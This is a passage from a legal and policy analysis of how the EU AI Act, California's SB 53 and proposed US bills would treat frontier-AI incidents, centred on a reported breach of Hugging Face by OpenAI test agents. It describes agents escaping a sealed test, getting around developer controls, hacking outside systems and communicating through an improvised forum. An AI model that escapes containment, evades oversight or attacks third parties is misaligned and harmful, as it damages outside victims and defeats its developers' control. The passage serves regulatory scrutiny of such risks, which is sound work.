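| Injury | Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days, for any bodily injury from loss of control or stolen or altered weights |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | If serious and irreversible | 2 days, if serious and irreversible | Only as part of a catastrophe |
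| Damage to property | If serious | 15 days, if serious | Only as part of a catastrophe, above $1 billion |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days | Not listed |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Not listed | Not listed | 15 days, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The code's deadlines start on the day a company learns that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

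### The Hugging Face breach under each text

Nobody reported a death or an injury from the breach, so under the AI Act the answer depends on infrastructure, property and fundamental rights.

The infrastructure category is hard to satisfy. Many developers depend on Hugging Face, but a lawyer would first have to show that it counts as critical infrastructure. The disruption would also have to be irreversible, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Owners with good backups can reverse most damage to computer systems, so this condition could exclude even a serious attack on a power grid.

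The Act sets no minimum figure for "serious harm to property". Hugging Face had to investigate the breach and replace credentials, which costs money, but it is unclear whether unauthorised access to data counts as harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, the breach fits the fundamental-rights category better, because EU data-protection law protects a fundamental right. When it first disclosed the breach, Hugging Face was still checking whether any customer or partner data had been affected.

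Lawyers and advisers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report of the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) thinks in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required a report. The disagreement is understandable because the breach caused obvious alarm but comparatively little of the harm that Article 3(49) lists.

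The code applies much more clearly. A break-in by hundreds of agents at another company is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, so OpenAI, which signed the code, had five days to report it. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI learned of the breach after 16 July and went public on 21 July, so the Commission must have heard within about five days. The code requires a written report, and an informal briefing may not count as one, but OpenAI also filed a written report.

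A company that has not signed the code could rely on the Act's narrower list. This is a practical problem because Meta has not signed, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) includes Meta's models among those involved in the recent hacking incidents. Two companies whose agents did the same thing could therefore have different reporting duties.

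The breach probably wasn't reportable in California. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The harm was also far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique". California's law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply, but the state would still have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An Attorney General could argue that the law required a report, but a company's lawyer could just as reasonably advise that it did not.

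Suppose the same agents had instead entered a grid operator's network and cut off a city's electricity for six hours, causing $40 million of damage. California would still not have required a report under the loss-of-control category, but it would have if one patient had died when a ventilator lost power. In the EU, the blackout might not count as irreversible disruption, but $40 million of damage would probably count as serious harm to property. The code's five-day deadline for cyber breaches would apply whether or not anyone died.

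California's approach spares officials a report for every security problem, but it makes the duty to report depend on the outcome, which may be partly luck. The agents' behaviour and the failure of OpenAI's safeguards would be equally informative whether or not the hospital's backup generator worked.

### The other two events under the same definitions

SB 53 would have done little about the espionage campaign even if it had been in force, because espionage does not necessarily injure anyone and a person supervised the models at the important decisions. The AI Act's definition also fits espionage poorly unless the stolen data included personal information. Only the code clearly covers the campaign, since it applies whenever a model is involved in a serious cyberattack, regardless of who chose the target. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it publicly two months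 later. Under the code, it should have told the AI Office within five days of learning that its models were involved.

None of the three texts made the Mythos release a reportable incident, because no harmful event had occurred. They address dangerous capabilities through assessments. The code requires companies to test for offensive cyber capability, and the EU's guidance includes staged access for vetted users among its suggested safeguards, according to Mondaq's article on large models. In California, giving a model to outside partners for their own use counts as deployment, so even a restricted release like this one requires a transparency report.

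Legislators had therefore prepared reasonably well for a company that discovers a dangerous capability and restricts its own model, but less well for a European regulator that wants to examine the model for itself.

### Foreseen dangers and missing provisions

The drafters deserve some credit for their foresight. The AI Act's recital 110, the code and SB 53's findings all name cyberattacks and loss of control, which critics had often dismissed as science fiction. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told the news agency AFP that the law had anticipated incidents of this kind (Boursorama, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, 2026).

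The drafters mostly imagined harm after release, though. The EU based its duties on putting a product on the market, and New York's abandoned ban concerned releasing a model. In the July incidents, the danger arose during the tests meant to inform the decision to release. California partly foresaw this and requires summaries of assessments of risk from internal use, but its definition of an incident still depends on serious harm.

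Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, because a developer has to remove some safeguards, as OpenAI did, to learn the most its model can do. Laws that require more testing without rules for containing it could increase this risk. Requiring fewer tests would be the wrong response, but drafters could have required stricter isolation when a company switches off a model's protections.

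The laws also describe incidents as if one system caused one event. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk systems, for doing this. They wanted the guidance to recognise harm caused by interactions between systems. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and share values fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

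This objection applies only partly to the Hugging Face incident. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company was accountable for them. If agents from three developers exchanged information and a fourth developer's agent used it to enter the grid, deciding who should report would be harder. Even with one developer, a company that examines each agent separately may see hundreds of minor irregularities without recognizing that together they form an attack.

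A third weakness, mainly in the American laws, is that their reporting rules leave out much of the damage below the catastrophic thresholds. A $1 billion threshold makes sense for deciding which dangers justify a special safety framework, but less sense for deciding which incidents regulators should hear about. The drafters of SB 53 accepted the case for gathering evidence early, but their definition of an incident excludes much of that evidence.

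### Does the EU Act reach an unreleased model?

In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI disclosed that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses this fact to ask whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer has never released, a question the negotiators of 2023 left unclear.

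Those who doubt that the EU AI Act applies have a good argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to describe an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service.

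Article 2(8) contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it helps the Commission less than it first appears to. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate, temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data about a system's intended purpose. OpenAI had planned a test inside a sealed environment, and its agents turned that test into something the company had not planned.

Article 55, however, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release or use, which suggests that development is not wholly outside the law. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. This reading works well for a model that later goes on sale, because its provider must be able to show how it dealt with risks during development, but it is less convincing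 for a model that is never sold.

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model kept in-house is outside the Act. Recital 97 gives this view some support. It says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties might apply to an internal model that does essential work on a commercial product, such as writing the code for its successor. But a recital cannot impose a duty that the articles leave out.

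The Commission has described in more than one way how the Act applies to models in testing. An official who spoke to Euronews anonymously said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the breach affected customers in the EU.

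If the Act applies only after a model escapes, OpenAI had no duty under it to contain the model during testing, and it is hard to say which duty the company broke when containment failed. The Commission could answer that OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce risks all along, and that officials choose not to enforce it until something goes wrong. That answer depends on the broad lifecycle reading, which is the point in dispute.

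According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the Commission likens an escaped model to a virus that leaks from a laboratory. The comparison shows why people outside a laboratory have an interest in what happens inside it. But governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses before anything leaks, so the comparison supports safety rules during testing better than it supports waiting until a model has escaped.

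Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks and recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Yet he was also one of four members of the European Parliament who complained in September that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing, and that this leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Boursorama reports that the Commission rejects this claim. Benifei's two statements are compatible, because the first concerns released models. His complaint is still awkward for the Commission, because he is one of the Act's principal authors.

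Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around terms such as "placing on the market", and thought using its powers against unreleased models raised "complex interpretive questions". On the text alone, the Commission seems to have the better case if a model reaches the market; otherwise the doubters do. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, and a company would first have to challenge the Commission.

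In the meantime, the AI Office can avoid part of the problem by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they secure and monitor their released models. Both companies sell models that are clearly covered and have signed the code. Officials will learn a good deal from the answers about the rest of the companies' practices.

### The incidents that OpenAI did not report

The dispute over testing also affects less publicized incidents. In September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit the flaw.

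A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Soares says the AI Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it is difficult to identify any harm on the Act's list, though a successful attack on a registry that many programmers use would more easily qualify.

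Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported its worst known breach but not the others. That may well be right, but OpenAI would also have had to know what its agents were doing, because reporting deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Outside researchers made the RubyGems incident public about four months after it happened, and Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old tests.

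A developer that monitors its agents poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report, and may look safer than one that checks carefully. Shorter deadlines would not solve this, and regulators would also need to require adequate monitoring. The code expects signatories to track serious incidents, but the Commission has yet to show what level of monitoring it considers sufficient.

The EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, shares the concern. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' account of the panel's October meeting, the experts warned that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also told Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. In August, before the RubyGems disclosure,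 Benifei complained in Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza* (2026) that authorities too often learned of problems from the companies themselves.

OpenAI announced a new internal framework in mid-September to speed up its incident reporting, and disclosed more cases of models taking unexpected actions. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Both steps are useful, but they do not settle how severe an incident must be before the law requires a report.

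### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Borak reported on 26 August that, following the hacking incidents, more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent by the 26th.

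Mondaq's article separates the Commission's requests into two groups. The larger group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance, so the number 30 is not the size of an investigation into hacking. The other requests concerned safety: how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients of the safety requests.

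On 14 October, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays the claim that the office sent its requests after it found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. She adds that Virkkunen did not name either company in Dublin.

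The three topics that Virkkunen listed in October match those of the August safety requests, so Euronews may have been describing the same requests in stronger terms rather than a new investigation. Virkkunen had told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, one of the questions was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, which plainly reflects the summer's events.

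Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that at the same meeting Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. If the problem is that widespread, it would make sense to question the whole industry about its testing, not only the two companies with the most publicity.

A request for information is an early step. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the replies are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. The Next Web quotes the lawyer Elisabetta Righini's warning that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". By mid-October nobody had reported a finding that either company had broken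 the Act. AFP reports only that several unnamed providers had complied with the Commission's requests.

Timing may limit what the inquiries can achieve. The Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission could fine anyone, and a company fined for conduct that had ended by then could fairly object that the punishment was retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company's safeguards were still inadequate in the autumn.

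Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, thinks information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that even if the Commission uses its strongest remedy and restricts a model, the company may reply that it has fixed the problem or already replaced the model. He thinks regulators should concentrate on preventing the next incident and could, for example, restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

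### Access to models kept from Europe

Lack of access to Mythos also limited European supervision. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to the model for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to AFP, the US government had severely restricted the model's distribution outside the United States, and a European official thought this could happen again.

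The AI Office could not compel access in June, and the powers it gained in August might not have been enough either. If a company never makes its most capable model available in Europe, it can argue that it has not placed the model on the EU market. Withholding the model would protect Europeans from customers who might misuse it, but would also make it harder for European officials to check the developer's assessment or prepare for an attack by someone who steals the weights.

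Even with a clear right to test the model, the EU would face the same problem as Britain if the US government forbade the developer to share it. The Commission could fine the company or restrict its other products, but the European official quoted by AFP acknowledged that confronting the American companies would be difficult because the EU depends heavily on US technology. Benifei proposes a European public institute for AI and closer cooperation with countries such as Canada. These measures might eventually give Europe more expertise and bargaining power, but they would not have given inspectors access to Mythos in April.

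### Liability and the proposed repairs

The Commission denies that Europe needs new safeguards. When reporters asked about Anthropic's call in September for companies to slow AI development, a spokesman said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless announced that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to control the pace of development.

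The four members of Parliament want to close what they call legislative gaps, and they regret that the EU gave up on making AI providers liable for the damage they cause. That effort included the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for victims to sue by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did.

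Those rules would have helped Hugging Face only a little. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, so Hugging Face did not need a presumption that the model caused the intrusion. The disclosure rules covered high-risk systems, not models under test. Hugging Face would still have had to show that OpenAI was at fault. The presumption could have been more useful against a developer that denied involvement or had kept poor records.

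An advantage of liability over the reporting rules is that nobody has to decide in advance whether an event is catastrophic. A company that causes $5 million of damage owes $5 million. The prospect of paying could also encourage developers to isolate their tests properly before a regulator has worked out the technical requirements. Liability is less effective at deterring the largest disasters, because a developer cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and money cannot remedy mass casualties.

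The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must apply it from December 2026. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. An escaped agent fits that description fairly well. He questioned whether it should be enough for a company to say it did not want the escape, or whether authorities should look at what it did to prevent one. The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its own losses.

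Older laws cover some of the rest. Mondaq's article on the escape explains that a company whose systems an AI agent has entered must report a breach of personal data, just as it would if a human hacker had broken in. This duty falls on the victim, and computer-crime law is less clear about who is responsible for an agent that nobody told to attack. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

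Pandit also wants a liability rule, but he told AFP that the AI Act already requires providers to market models that are considered safe, and that the EU can use its cybersecurity and data-protection laws too. Using these existing laws may be the quickest way to respond to many incidents. They would help less in the RubyGems case if, as OpenAI says, the agents retrieved only public information and there was no data breach to report.

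## Bills in the United States Congress, 2025 and 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when the incidents of 2026 began, so its members could refer to real break-ins when drafting. Between July and December they introduced, announced or circulated at least seven bills. The main July bill extended the states' disclosure rules and added a power to stop a model in an emergency. By December some drafters wanted to require federal approval before a model's release and to limit how fast models improve.

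### From blocking state laws to writing a federal one

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The senators could cite expert warnings but no disaster, so they proposed that the government collect the missing evidence itself.

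The White House and many Republicans in Congress were more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump issued an executive order against such laws. The office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two months later the White House told Utah's state senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill much like California's SB 53. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

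*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about the security risks of AI before the mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft covered so much that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so the sponsors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 23 July, they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties.

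### California's definition with one addition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is in the weapons clause, where Obernolte and Trahan added "cyber weapon" to California's list and replaced expert-level help with "assistance that is not publicly available".

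The addition matters for a criminal who directs a model to attack the power grid, because California's definition probably leaves him out. His attack would count under the federal bill if the model helped him develop or release a cyber weapon. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". A program written to open circuit breakers must be one, but a set of stolen passwords probably isn't, even though passwords are enough for many intrusions.

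The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly. In California, a developer must report a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. The federal bill lists "loss of control of such model" with no further condition, and gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have been reportable, even though it began inside a test, because the bill covers models that a company only uses internally. A late report could cost up to $1 million per day.

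The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so the sponsors had probably settled most of it before they knew about the breach. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill might not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

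### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Further duties apply in tiers, and a company moves up a tier only if it passes tests of both its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
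|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | any | any | report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit; register; report on internal use |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test of $500 million a year leaves out. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion of investors' money and earned $60 million would count as large under the federal bill. Most of the duties would still not apply to a laboratory with no revenue, as in California.

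A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which in California each company designs for itself. The Under Secretary would also review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set each threshold so that it captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the right adjustment would be to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

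### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The auditors in Illinois check whether a company kept its promises. The FRONTIER Act would also require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether those promises were good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

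The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. No state law on frontier models has such a test. The bill would write a comparison of expected costs and benefits directly into statute, but nobody has the probabilities needed to make it.

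Suppose a model's benefits are worth $300 million a year (an invented figure) and the only danger is a $10 billion attack on the grid. A pessimistic verifier who puts the chance of an attack at 5% a year would calculate an expected annual loss of $500 million and must find the safeguards inadequate. An optimistic verifier who puts it at 0.1% would pass the model, because the expected loss is only $10 million. Since the developer chooses among licensed verifiers, it has an obvious reason to look for an optimist. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest don't prevent this, because a verifier who sincerely believes the risk is low has no such conflict.

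A very profitable model could also pass with safeguards that most people would find too weak, because the test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, without measuring whether one more precaution would be worth its cost. If the benefits were $2 billion a year, even the pessimist would have to accept an expected loss of $500 million, although a further safeguard costing $100 million might halve that loss. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count or how a verifier should weigh deaths against revenue.

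Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of regulation, thinks competition will improve the verifiers' methods, because the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". This works when failures are frequent enough to show which verifiers are careless. If a catastrophe is expected once in twenty years or once in a thousand, a careless verifier could keep its licence for a long time, and a careful one might lose its licence after a single unlucky event. Verifiers would face few other penalties, since the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

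The bill would require a developer to answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days. It would not itself require the developer to follow them, although the Under Secretary's rules could specify when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom supports the bill but asks for more tools to make companies close such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### The emergency order

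Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The state laws have no counterpart to this section.

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a very large harm. "Imminent" therefore describes the risk rather than the harm. Under a literal reading, a model on sale today that gives someone a small but real chance of crippling the grid in five years presents a catastrophic risk now, and the Secretary could stop it. A court might well require the harm itself to be near, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The bill sets no minimum probability under either reading.

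The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts behind it and the main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them and attach the result, but section 8 does not require the department to publish any. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but may reject the advice.

All of this takes time, so the bill allows a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. An order served on 1 March could proceed like this:

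| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | the provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on 11 March |
| 15 April | the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 11 July | a final order issued on 12 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. However, the hearing officer works for the Secretary, and the bill does not define "adequate". Each renewal of a final order lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer meets its conditions.

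Courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days without replacing it, the company may never get a ruling on whether it was justified. Challenges to a final order go to the federal district court in Washington, which may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary reasoned properly from the evidence, and does not decide afresh how dangerous the model is. When there are reasonable arguments for both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of the danger, an order based on the pessimistic view will probably survive.

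The sponsors balanced this considerable power, which rests on a disputed estimate, with an unusual restriction. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies against informal pressure, but the government could still act on other grounds. Earlier in 2026, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted around the end of June (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

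Violating an order could cost $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison. But somebody has to notice the danger before an order can be issued, and OpenAI had not noticed it in mid-July.

### What would happen to the state laws

A clause in the June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states protested that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that the clause made it harmful on balance.

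The July bill covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date. It forbids states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection, and their rules on how businesses use AI, protecting minors and government purchasing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the targets. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive because it falls outside the three areas.

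Companies would get one set of rules instead of three that already differ on deadlines and audits. But the bill as written would not delay pre-emption, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create a reporting system and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. If a model escaped in the third month after enactment, no American law of this kind would require a report. Pre-emption also applies to developers of every size, so a state could not require a company below 10²⁶ FLOP to report a near-catastrophe, although the federal bill would not require that report either.

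Pre-emption soon lost support. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, which she called "a federal floor". Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor would remove much of what the original offered companies, because a national developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

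### Three proposals in December

Two stronger texts joined the revised FRONTIER Act in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on the 3rd, the date of his press release as carried by the Targeted News Service. The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy circulated a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same short name for a different proposal. Lau and colleagues list his July bill as the Secure AI Development Act, with a testing framework and voluntary incident reports.)

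Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | Revised FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | independent verifiers | independent verifiers | government evaluators inside the companies |
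| Before release | no binding federal safety standard | federal approval | federal safety standard |
| Automated AI research | disclosure and audits | no direct limit | limits on growth; required human oversight |
| Republican sponsor | no | no | yes |

The bills differ on who has to act when the evidence is unclear, as the row on release shows. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer can release a model unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it. MONITOR requires officials to approve a model before release, so uncertainty counts against the developer. The SAFE draft is closer to MONITOR because a model must meet standards first. Those standards apply to internal use as well as release, so they would cover the kind of research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

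The sponsors drew openly on the summer's events to argue that developers were losing control of their AI models. Nobody making that argument in 2024 had an example to give. Schiff had written in September that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

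The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. None of the 2026 break-ins involved a model building its successor, so this part of the bill again addresses a harm that has not occurred.

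A limit on inputs is easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. CAISI could, for instance, forbid a company to use more than twice the training compute it used the year before, and anyone with the records could check. A limit on capabilities needs an agreed measure of capability, which legislators still lack. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation with a simpler rule, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Enforcing a waiting period requires measuring nothing but time, but the rule would delay a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

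The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face breach fits that description exactly, and if the rule applies without proof of fault, Hugging Face would have had a much simpler claim. The rule fits the criminal's attack on the grid less well, because the model is then doing what its user intends. The July FRONTIER Act gives victims no new claim against developers, so victims would still have to rely on ordinary state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft from September with a duty of care, the kind of rule that California's legislature passed and then abandoned after the veto. The September draft would also have overridden state laws.

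Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months, so a law signed in January 2027 would take full effect in July 2028. By comparison, only three months separated the announcement of Mythos from the Hugging Face breach. The July FRONTIER Act would also be slow. Its licensing rules could take 180 days, and verifiers would start work up to a year after the first one is licensed.

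### The proposal for a ban

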